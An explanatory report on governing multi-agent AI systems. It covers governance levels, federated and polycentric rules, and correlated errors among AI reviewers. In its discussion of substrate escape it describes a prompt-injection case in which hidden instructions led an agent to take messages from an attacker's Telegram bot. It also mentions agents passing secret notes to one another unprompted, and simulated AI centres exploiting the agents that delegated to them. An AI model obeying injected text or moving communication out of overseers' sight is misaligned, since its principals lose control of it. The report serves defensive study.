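# Governance of multi-agent AI ecosystems: coordination, safety assurance and responsibility

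## AI agents, the links between them and what governing them means

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work towards a goal over many steps. Companies and individuals now run such agents, and these agents increasingly interact. One firm's agent may hand work to another's, bargain with it, or read a file or price the other has produced. When the agents belong to several parties and come and go, they form a multi-agent ecosystem. Governing an ecosystem means deciding who may direct, limit and stop the agents in it, how anyone can know that the ecosystem as a whole works as intended, and who is responsible for the results.

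The vocabulary for AI agents, the links between them and their governance is new. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly complete version. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the study for the Australian government.

### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot that takes a question and returns an answer, an AI agent works in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts on its surroundings with tools, observes the outcome and uses it to plan again. A coding agent asked to repair a program that crashes on start-up might read the error message, guess at a cause, edit a file, run the program again, get a different error and revise its guess. No one specifies this sequence in advance. Reid and colleagues use the loop to distinguish agents from other software, such as a language model that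 works through a fixed series of steps.

The model is only one part of an agent. The harness is the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The scaffold adds particular tools, a memory or access to other services. The harness matters for governance because it can contain checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval. The fewer checkpoints there are, the more autonomy the agent has. One specification can also run as many copies, each of which has its own context (the text available to the model) and counts as a separate agent.

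Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "negotiate" as shorthand for patterns of output that would count as planning or negotiating in a person. They do not claim that human-like intent lies behind the output.

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets entry conditions instead of defining the term. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment as well as converse, and handle loosely worded instructions. Adoption figures depend heavily on the definition used. In a survey by the vendor ChapsVision, *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, 51% of respondents reported agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed a true agent by ChapsVision's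 criteria.

### How several agents become a system

AI agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect what one another do or know, so ten agents working in separate sealed folders don't form one. In a multi-agent system, agent A's behavior depends partly on agent B, and nobody can fully predict it from A's design alone. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel that carries one agent's effect on another.

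Suppose a company needs server hardware and gives a purchasing agent a specification, a budget and a delivery date. The agent goes to an online marketplace where several suppliers run sales agents that quote prices, answer questions and accept orders. It compares the offers, bargains with some of the sales agents and places an order in the company's name.

The company is the purchasing agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The suppliers and their agents are its counterparties. Some links in this market are direct, as when one agent sends another a message or calls a function that the other makes available. Others are indirect, as when a supplier's agent changes its listed price after reading a rival's listing. The rival's agent may respond in turn, though neither has contacted the other. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent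 systems* (2026), the Australian government's plain-language summary of the Gradient Institute study, gives the example of two sellers' agents that watch and match each other's prices.

Shared files can work in the same way as prices. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, can run a team of agents with a common task list. An agent that finishes one task claims the next free one, so its choice depends on what the others have already taken. The team's direct messages are also files, because each agent has a mailbox file that its teammates write to. The technical medium is therefore a poor guide to the kind of link, since a direct message is addressed to a particular agent while a task list entry is for any agent that reads it.

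Indirect links are easy to overlook because nobody has to build them, so a firm can end up running a multi-agent system without deciding to. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that left notes for one another as files in a repository, apparently without being told to. In a more ordinary case, two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar or document.

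Every link needs a medium, such as a network, a protocol, a file system or a marketplace. These media form the agents' shared environment, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. People can build infrastructure on it, such as registries of agents' identities, common logs, reputation scores and payment systems. In the hardware purchase, the marketplace is part of the shared environment, and its operator writes the rules for listing and bidding even if it runs no agents. How much governance applies to a link depends on whether the link stays inside one organisation, reaches another under a contract or platform terms, or reaches an unknown party on the open web.

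### Governance, coordination, assurance and responsibility

Reid and colleagues define governance as the lasting means by which a principal directs, limits and monitors its agents and remains accountable for outcomes. That definition starts from a single principal, but an ecosystem has several, so the term must also cover the rules that principals agree among themselves and those that a marketplace or a legislature sets for all of them.

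Governance is distinct from alignment, though the two are sometimes confused. Alignment is a property of an agent, namely whether it pursues the goals its principal intends. Suppose the purchasing agent and a supplier's agent are each perfectly aligned with their own company. They still work towards different prices, and their alignment doesn't settle how long an offer stands, who may cancel an order or what records each side must keep. Somebody has to make rules for these matters, and the rules also have to work when a counterparty is poorly aligned or when the other side can't check its alignment.

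Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to fit one another's. Coordination differs from communication, since the price-watching agents can coordinate without a message, and two agents can exchange messages and still do the same job twice. The term is neutral and also covers harmful cases, such as a cartel.

The Gradient Institute study uses "assurance" in two ways. In its glossary, assurance activities build justified confidence in the agent system as a whole, through work such as evaluations and audits. In its causal model, they check whether the safeguards work, but not whether the agents themselves are reliable. Both uses fit a single definition of assurance as producing and checking evidence that a system and its safeguards work as claimed. A test provides one piece of that evidence. If the company runs the purchasing agent through a thousand simulated purchases, it learns how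 the agent performed in the simulation. To be confident about the real marketplace, the company also needs grounds for thinking that the simulated suppliers resemble real ones and that the agent it tested is the one it will run.

Responsibility for an outcome means having to answer for it, by explaining it, putting it right or paying. It differs from causation, the factual matter of whose actions produced the outcome, which is established through attribution. The responsible party may not be the one that caused the outcome. If a dog bites the postman, for example, the owner pays. An agent is somewhat like the dog, since it can cause things but, as Reid and colleagues point out, the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter it. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on what it may do. In *How to ensure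 the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems*, Hodjat, a chief technology officer at the IT company Cognizant, expects that for the foreseeable future humans will remain the only ones who bear responsibility.

### Risk factors, failures and safeguards

Reid and colleagues trace failures along a causal path from risk factors to consequences. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. For example, a pan of oil left unattended on a hot stove is a risk factor for fire, though usually no fire starts. A failure mode is a specific way for things to go wrong, in this case the oil burning, and the mechanism is that the oil heats past its ignition point. The consequence is the harm that follows if nobody contains the fire.

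A thermostat that cuts the power to the stove is a preventive safeguard because it acts before there is a fire. A smoke alarm and a fire blanket are recovery safeguards because they limit the damage after a fire starts. Testing the alarm once a month is an assurance activity, which checks only whether the alarm works. Reid and colleagues use the term "foundational controls" for whatever the other safeguards depend on, such as the wiring for the thermostat and the alarm ("control" is their word for a safeguard). For agents, they have in mind things like identity records and logs.

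One risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, and one safeguard can protect against several. How many safeguards are worth having depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. For example, a home and a hospital can reasonably equip their kitchens differently against the same fire. The study therefore offers a range of safeguards without prescribing any.

It also matters who can act. The firm that runs an agent can put some safeguards in place alone, but other safeguards require the marketplace operator or several firms acting together.

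### What was in use in 2026

Staufer and colleagues' index covers 30 products, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They class 12 as chat applications with tools, 5 as agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 as platforms for automating business processes. Nearly all of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

Agents work in groups most visibly in coding, which suits them because a program can check much of the output and errors surface quickly. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes several arrangements in Claude Code. The main agent can start subagents, which each do a side task and return a summary. A script can run many subagents and check their findings against each other. One command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Agent teams, in which the workers message each other directly, remain experimental and off by default. Once a user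 switches the feature on, a team can form without the user requesting one.

Companies control customer-facing agents much more tightly. According to Reid and colleagues, these agents typically extract information from submitted documents or answer queries by following a handbook. Some of these products nominally consist of several agents, with a router passing the customer's query and its full context to a specialist. Often only one agent is active at a time, so the agents interact little.

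Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes have far more freedom, because they take open-ended requests and their users don't need a compliance department's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Consumer agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services, which creates unplanned links between those companies and outside agents.

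Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents on purpose. They consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. These organisations had plenty of agents but were not building systems of explicitly connected ones, except in coding tools. The researchers had yet to see a firm link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The sample is small (the acknowledgements thank ten people for consultation on industry practice), and the researchers call their account a snapshot.

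Older data show the same pattern. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 67 systems whose users were reported, 92.5% mainly served people, and only about five served other software. About 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The respondents probably skew towards the researchers' own networks, and the field changes so quickly that year-old results may be out of date.

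Vendors' figures sound different from the Australian finding but don't really contradict it. Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* cites a finding by the data company Databricks that multi-agent use rose 327% in four months of 2025. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* reports that the average organisation has 12 agents. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for processes that span several teams. The 327% growth may have started from a very low base, an organisation's 12 agents may have no links to one another, and a single agent can carry out a multi-stage workflow.

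The best counter-evidence is more recent. In November, Lorica (2026) reported in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that DBS Bank in Singapore uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and that agents at the American utility Duke Energy coordinate engineering simulations for grid planning. In both cases people make the final judgement. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, but reports that a chain exists are more credible than claims about how much it saves. So by late 2026 some large firms were deliberately connecting many agents, though each example is confined to a single organisation and serves a fairly specific purpose.

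Evidence of agents dealing with other companies' agents is thinner, and much of it comes from payment firms preparing to handle such transactions. In December 2025 Visa counted hundreds of controlled purchases that agents had initiated with its partners, and some business-to-business buying was in closed beta. A later Visa programme lets participants test such payments with live cards and real merchants. These purchases need an agent only on the buyer's side. In June, Mastercard (2026) announced a payment service for agents that buy from and sell to each other and named more than 30 early supporters, but the announcement mostly describes what such agents "could" do. The server purchase, with agents on both sides, is still ahead of most practice. Even so, the card networks were competing by November to own the rules that determine when an agent has permission to pay, according to PYMNTS's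 *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

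## Who has authority over the agents

Card networks want to write the rules for agents' payments because a buying agent and a selling agent may have no other rules in common. Reid and colleagues classify deployments on a similar basis, by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. In practice, this means finding out which rules both principals have accepted and who can enforce them. Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under rules they all accept. In an open environment, the agents share no governing framework.

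These levels don't depend on how capable the agents are. The company's purchasing agent could work at all three in one afternoon without any change. It could ask an in-house inventory agent how many servers are in storage, order more from a supplier under a standing agreement and search the web for a cheaper offer.

### What one organisation can do at each level

An organisation that governs every agent can act alone. It sets the agents' goals and permissions and controls the environment they share. In a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra, for example, agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. The organisation trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from and how it is set up. Errors can still spread from one agent to the next, but the organisation has the authority to fix any it finds.

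Under federated governance, a buyer doesn't know how the supplier's agent works, so its trust in the agent depends on the shared rules and on whoever enforces them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common international framework.

*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary for Australian businesses, illustrates the open environment with an agent that browses websites for the best price on materials. The agent may meet a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, and it can't check which. It can then base trust only on what it can verify, which is often nothing. It could judge the other party by its past behaviour, but an adversary can behave well in many small deals to cheat in a large one.

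Several safeguards pass out of a single organisation's reach along the way:

| Safeguard | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the format of messages | The organisation sets it | The shared framework sets and enforces it | The organisation can only restrict what its own agent accepts |
| Reconstructing what happened | From the organisation's own logs | From all participants' logs, if the framework lets investigators join them | From its own logs and whatever others volunteer |
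| Testing the whole system | The organisation can do it | Participants have to do it together | The organisation can test its own agent against simulated counterparties |
| Halting a failure that spreads | The organisation stops its agents | The framework's operator can slow or pause everyone | Each operator can halt only its own platform |
| Undoing an action | The organisation can often roll it back | Through a cooling-off period or dispute process, if the rules provide one | With the counterparty's cooperation or through the courts |

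The last row matters most when payments are involved. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware, then realises it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that took several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the same company, somebody could cancel the order, but an outside supplier may already have shipped the goods, leaving the buyer with the marketplace's dispute process.

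### The agreement and the infrastructure

Federated governance has two layers. The agreement layer contains what the principals commit to by contract, such as how they must configure their agents, how they settle disputes and who bears which losses. The infrastructure layer includes the message formats and protocols the agents use, and shared systems for checking identities, enforcing formats and monitoring the agents as a population.

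Each layer needs the other to be effective. The infrastructure can reject an order with an empty "deadline" field, but the agreement has to define whether the deadline is the day the goods leave the warehouse or the day they arrive. An agreement can forbid sellers' agents to collude on prices, but the ban has little effect unless somebody can monitor prices across all the sellers. The layers also differ in speed, because software can block a message in milliseconds but people need time to resolve a contract dispute.

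Reid and colleagues distinguish federated arrangements by whether the participants or a mediator set the rules, and by whether the participants' interests are shared or divergent. In a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but no customer data. The participants in that trial made the rules and wanted the same thing. A buyer and a supplier with a standing agreement also make their own rules, but they want different prices. Agents from the software company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

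A business that lets trusted customers connect their agents to its service agent acts as a mediator. The participants broadly cooperate, because customers accept the business's terms of use and both sides want the query resolved. A marketplace such as Amazon is also a mediator, but it sets the rules for sellers whose pricing software competes.

A mediator can settle on rules faster than a committee of rivals, but participants then depend on how it uses its power. One thing that restrains it is that they can leave. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, work out how far that threat goes. In their model, agents can form a group, hand their decisions to one member (the centre) and split a fixed cost κ equally. With m members, everyone pays κ/m, including the centre. If one member leaves, the centre's own share rises by

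κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/(m(m − 1))

If the cost is 60 per round, for example, losing one of three members raises the centre's share by 10, but losing one of ten raises it by only about 0.67. As the group grows, each member's share shrinks and the centre gains less by keeping any one member.

Now suppose the centre can exploit one member for a gain of d per round. The member is locked in for L rounds, after which it detects the exploitation and leaves with probability α. After each round, play continues with probability δ. The centre has no reason to exploit the member as long as

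αδᴸ · κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)

The left side is the expected loss if the member leaves, and the right side is the gain during the lock-in. The loss shrinks roughly with the square of the group's size, so above a certain size the threat of one member leaving no longer deters the centre. Better detection raises that size limit, and a longer lock-in lowers it.

A marketplace differs slightly from such a centre, since it earns fees from its sellers instead of splitting a cost with them, but the same arithmetic may explain why one seller among thousands has little leverage. The model may even overstate that leverage, because in it nobody replaces a member who leaves. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, reputation, legal sanctions or a collective walkout can keep a larger centre honest.

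### Polycentric governance

If a single centre becomes hard to hold to account as it grows, one alternative is to have several. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Elinor Ostrom, 2010) traces this idea to a debate about American cities. In the 1950s, many scholars thought metropolitan areas were chaotic because dozens of separate governments served each one. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called such arrangements polycentric, meaning they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that these centres could still function as a system if they took account of one another by competing, making contracts or taking their conflicts to a central mechanism.

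Later fieldwork on policing supported the case for polycentric systems. Ostrom reports that she and her colleagues never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at providing direct services to citizens. They also found little duplication, since two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people across 80 metropolitan areas. In her account, polycentric systems do well because each unit makes rules for a domain it knows, and the units watch and learn from one another.

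In open environments, nobody has the standing to impose rules on everyone. Any common rules have to come from separate bodies, such as standards groups, payment networks and registries, each of which covers only the agents whose principals sign up. Reid and colleagues call this voluntary arrangement "polycentric governance".

Their version is weaker than Ostrom's, though. A police department has a territory and legal powers, and a resident can't opt out of it. Ostrom also gives larger units the important job of dealing with those who don't contribute and with "local tyrants". On the open web, no larger unit yet does this for agents. Even for human institutions, the evidence for polycentric governance is less settled than enthusiasm for it suggests. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues note in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume it is effective, and Ostrom accepts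 that no arrangement eliminates opportunism.

The limited evidence about AI agents specifically includes ten simulations that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran of their delegation game, each with 30 language-model agents. Several centres repeatedly emerged, but they didn't last. Cost sharing drew agents towards the larger groups, the centres exploited them, and the agents left and formed new groups. The researchers also compared two OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol, in identical situations. Both were about equally willing to lead, but Sol started exploiting members more often. The game is stylised, so it is weak evidence of how standards bodies run by people would behave, but the results are a reason not to assume that agents left to themselves will settle into a stable order.

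### Hard cases

Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, even a team. They would therefore class two divisions of one firm as federated if each governs its own agents, although the divisions look like singular governance because they answer to the same chief executive. This makes sense in a bank where the trading desk must not see what the advisory desk knows about a client, but it makes the level depend on how finely one divides the firm. Perhaps the best test is whether someone has authority over both sets of agents and would use it in time. The divisions also have an advantage over two separate companies, because head office can impose a rule when they fail to agree on one.

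Many firms rent their agents from a vendor, which may host the agent and update its underlying model. Reid and colleagues still class this as singular governance. They treat the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, because what matters to their classification is who has authority over the system, not who implements each safeguard. This classification works as long as the vendor follows the firm's instructions, but less well if the vendor can change the agent's behaviour without asking the firm.

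When a buyer and a supplier rent agents from the same vendor, neither has authority over the other's agent, but the vendor can restrict or switch off both. Both customers have also accepted the vendor's terms of use, so their agents share some governance even if they meet on the open web. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on one of three model families, so the companies behind those models may have more reach across open environments than anyone else. Whether they should use that reach to police other firms' dealings is a separate question.

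A customer-service bot is harder to place because its level can change from one conversation to the next. With a human customer, the firm governs the only agent involved. If the customer sends an agent instead, the firm doesn't control that agent. Reid and colleagues would call this federated if the customer has logged in, accepted the firm's terms and can be relied on to keep to them. Otherwise the bot is in an open environment.

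The firm often can't tell which of these it is dealing with. It could offer a separate access point for agents, but agents don't have to use it, and capable ones can increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. Here the customer makes the change, so it is less accurate to say that an organisation chooses its level. But the firm did choose to open the bot to the public, so it is safest to design for the least governed counterparty that might use it.

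Finally, an agent can leave a governed environment, which Reid and colleagues call "substrate escape". A counterparty might send a link, ask the agent to connect to an outside service or propose moving the conversation to another protocol. If the agent complies, it is dealing with strangers on a channel that the shared rules don't cover, and its principal may still believe that the rules apply.

Security researchers at Zenity Labs showed that this can happen. They hid instructions in material that an OpenClaw agent would read, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent set up a new chat connection, then accepted and answered messages from a Telegram bot that the researchers controlled.

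The organisation can apply the main safeguard itself by limiting the agent to a fixed list of services and making the software treat any address from a counterparty as text and never connect to it. Testers should then look for combinations of permitted tools that get around the list. An agent that can browse freely and install its own connections has no firm boundary, regardless of what its principal has signed.

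### Are open environments really ungoverned, and does one weak link spoil a system?

A lawyer might object that no environment is ungoverned. Agents act for principals who live or trade under some country's law, and the law against fraud applies whether or not anyone has signed a framework. Shipping seems to support this view, since ships cross many jurisdictions and their operators deal with strangers in a reasonably orderly way.

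But shipping relies on more than law. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) points out that ships carry tracking systems that reveal their location, speed, ownership and past routes, whereas most AI agents are virtually invisible. A buyer can't sue a counterparty it can't identify, and a lawsuit is too slow to stop an agent that completes a thousand transactions in a morning. Law is also present at all three levels, so the classification is based on the additional rules that bind both sides of a particular interaction and that somebody can enforce in time to affect the outcome.

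The objection still shows that "open" doesn't mean "lawless". It also suggests how the level could change. If a legislature required every trading agent to identify its principal, and a regulator could enforce this, parts of the open web would begin to look federated.

The worry about weak links is harder to address. If the least governed link determined the level of the whole system, a single agent looking up borrowers on the open web would put DBS Bank's entire credit-memo chain in an open environment. Nearly every useful system has such a link, so nearly all of them would end up in the same class and the classification would be pointless.

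Reid and colleagues define the levels by what binds any two agents in an interaction but elsewhere, somewhat inconsistently, refer to the minimum governance common to all interacting agents. The narrower, first definition is better because it classifies individual links. The link to the web search is then open, while the bank still has full authority over the other links.

One agent that searches the open web doesn't make the whole system an open environment, but a malicious instruction on a web page could still travel from that agent down the chain. The risk to the other agents depends on what the searching agent can pass to them. If it has no other permissions and can return only a company number and a date in a fixed format, an attacker can give the bank a wrong number but can hardly give orders to the other agents. If it returns free text that the others treat as instructions, they also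 need defences suited to an open environment.

### Narrow the agent or join a standard

An organisation can decide to keep its agents out of open environments. Reid and colleagues describe two options for organisations that do send them in, and these lead to very different designs.

One approach is to narrow what the agent can do. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings has an agent called Buddy that helps customers choose products. If an agent like this can only search a catalogue and give standard answers, even an attacker who controlled it completely could do little with it. To restrict an agent in this way, the organisation limits its tools, gives it written procedures to follow and ties its answers to approved documents. It then has some testers play a hostile counterparty and others play the agent's own model trying to break out of its restrictions. One organisation can do all of this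 on its own. But such an agent can't do much that nobody planned for, and people often want an agent because of that flexibility.

The other option is to leave the agent broad freedom and join voluntary standards that help it establish whom it can trust. For this to work, the agent must be able to connect to infrastructure that supports the standard, find other agents that use it and verify that they do. Little of this infrastructure is mature, though payments are further along than most areas. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. Reid and colleagues list it among the early patterns in open environments, but it looks more like a federation with Mastercard as the mediator. Governance may reach the open web this way, through separate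 federations that grow and perhaps connect.

Shared infrastructure can also become a weak point. Agents find many of their tools through public directories, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the share of servers offering such tools that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An AI-written tool isn't necessarily bad, but if a listed tool skews its results or copies the data that agents send it, there may be no review board to remove it. Agents that join a standard therefore still need to treat counterparties as potentially hostile.

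Limiting an agent's access is compatible with building shared infrastructure. Solomon advises businesses to assume that their agent might come under attack, limit what it can reach inside the organisation and configure it to use agreed standards. A narrow agent can still carry proof of whom it works for, and a firm can keep even a broad agent out of its payroll system. For most organisations in late 2026, narrowing the agent is the sensible first step because it works even if nobody else cooperates. But if every firm stops there, nobody will build the shared infrastructure, which Reid and colleagues expect to become expensive or impossible to add once large populations of agents are already at work.

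## Whether safe agents add up to a safe system

Narrowing an agent's scope makes that agent safer, but it makes the surrounding system safer only if safety carries over from the parts to the whole. Much current practice assumes that it does. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that alignment research, benchmarks and emerging regulation mostly evaluate models one at a time and ignore how they are connected.

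The inference from safe agents to a safe system needs four premises:

1. Each agent behaves safely when someone tests it alone.
2. Each agent behaves in the system as it did in the test.
3. When agents make mistakes, they make them independently, so one agent can catch what another gets wrong.
4. The system can cause harm only if at least one agent does something unsafe.

Agents sometimes err, so designers add reviewers and backups. These help less if they fail on the same cases as the agents they support, so the safety argument depends on the premise that failures are independent, which would be unnecessary if agents never erred.

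Even the safety of one agent is hard to establish. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often disagree about how to characterise single-agent failures or measure how often they occur. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses a story about a fishing fleet to argue that an ecosystem will also contain some unsafe agents. In the story, 90 of 100 boats turn back after a radio warning of whales. The other ten come home with a catch, so the captains who turned back have less reason to do so next time.

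But suppose that every agent has passed its tests. The other three premises can still fail.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

An agent in a system reads things its tester never showed it, mostly the output of other agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a simple naming game to study what effect this can have. They repeatedly paired two of 24 copies of a language model at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. The population still settled on a single letter, by about round 15 for three of the four models tested.

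Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the letters in their first choice, when their memories were empty. If agents have no preference, each letter should become the convention about equally often over many games, but some did so much more often than others.

The researchers looked for the cause in a game with only two letters. In the case they report in detail, an agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a success in its first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. A preference appeared by the third choice. An agent chose M with a probability of 0.848 after one history of Ms and Qs, but chose Q with a probability of 0.451 after the same history with the letters swapped. For an unbiased agent, the two probabilities would be equal. The favoured letter then turned up in more successful rounds, which made agents more likely to choose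 it again.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. It may be more accurate to say that each agent had a bias that doesn't show when its memory is empty. A tester could find it by giving a single agent various invented histories and comparing its choices. Testing in more contexts can therefore give somewhat better grounds for assuming that agents will behave in the system as they did in the test. But ten letters and five remembered rounds already allow ten billion possible histories of choices, and an agent that reads other agents' free text faces far more.

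### Four reviewers and a loan application

A preference for one letter is harmless, but Bajaj and colleagues ran a similar test on a decision that matters to people. They kept the agents the same and changed only how the agents were connected.

One experiment used 5,760 synthetic loan applications, one for each combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents reviewed each application, with fixed prompts that assigned them the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. All the agents in a run used the same model.

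In the sequential version, each of the four agents read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision. There are 24 possible orders of the agents. In the parallel version, the agents worked separately and a judge, also a language model, turned their recommendations into one decision.

The speaking order greatly affected how many applicants got a loan. The model sizes below are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

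| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which summarises every order tested. The main text gives narrower ranges, 67% to above 95% for the smallest model and a spread of 14 points for the 70-billion-parameter models, and doesn't explain the difference. The main text also lists a fourth open model, Mistral 7B, but the paper reports no results for it.

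Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. With the small model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of earlier errors. With the large models, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. When an earlier agent used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the risk manager tended to read it as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data.

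Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make these problems worse, but their results are mixed. Although the larger models deferred more to whichever agent spoke first, the spread between speaking orders fell from 59 points to about 21.

The large models' results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the later agents almost never depart from the first agent's decision. The first agent sees only the application, as it would if it worked alone, so the chain's approval rate would be roughly that agent's own rate, and changing the order would mostly change which agent's decision counts. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark, given without figures, that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each acts alone. Either way, a bank that set up four reviewers would in effect have one, and it wouldn't learn this by testing the reviewers individually.

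Separate reviews removed the effect of speaking order, but with the small model, the parallel system approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. It would do well on a fairness measure that compares approval rates between demographic groups, because it rejected almost nobody, but it would be useless to a lender. The same model working in sequence at least distinguished between applicants, approving 73% of those with low scores and 88% of those with high scores.

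With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the parallel system worked much better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. So the weak judge contributed at least as much to the failure as the parallel arrangement did. A test that gave the judge conflicting recommendations would probably have exposed the problem.

The experiment covers one task with synthetic data, and the models are well behind those in use in late 2026. Running every agent in a committee on the same model probably raised agreement, since the agents had the same blind spots. Approval rates also do not measure harm directly. But the results show that the same agents, with the same prompts and the same applications, can form systems that behave very differently. The size of the effect with current models is unknown.

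### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The value of a second opinion depends on how often the reviewers go wrong together. Suppose three agents check each payment and the majority decides. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of payments and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of payments. If all three are wrong on exactly the same payments, the majority is wrong on 10%, which is no better than a single reviewer.

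Most real panels fall somewhere in between. As a simple model, let the three agents act as one on a fraction c of the payments and err independently on the rest. Then c is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, and the majority is wrong at a rate of

0.028(1 − c) + 0.1c

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value for the correlation. Nine models from seven developers judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the majority in the payment example would be wrong 5.6% of the time, twice the rate for independent reviewers.

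This is only an illustration. Kohli's models erred on about a third of the items, not a tenth, and the correlation alone doesn't determine the result. If the chance of an error varied smoothly from payment to payment (following a beta distribution), the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time with the same correlation.

Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is

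k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

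A panel of judges can still be useful when its members make many of the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any of its members. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they didn't. Adding a model from a new family therefore helps more than giving an existing model a new prompt, though models from different families also share many errors.

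*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second, larger set of models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

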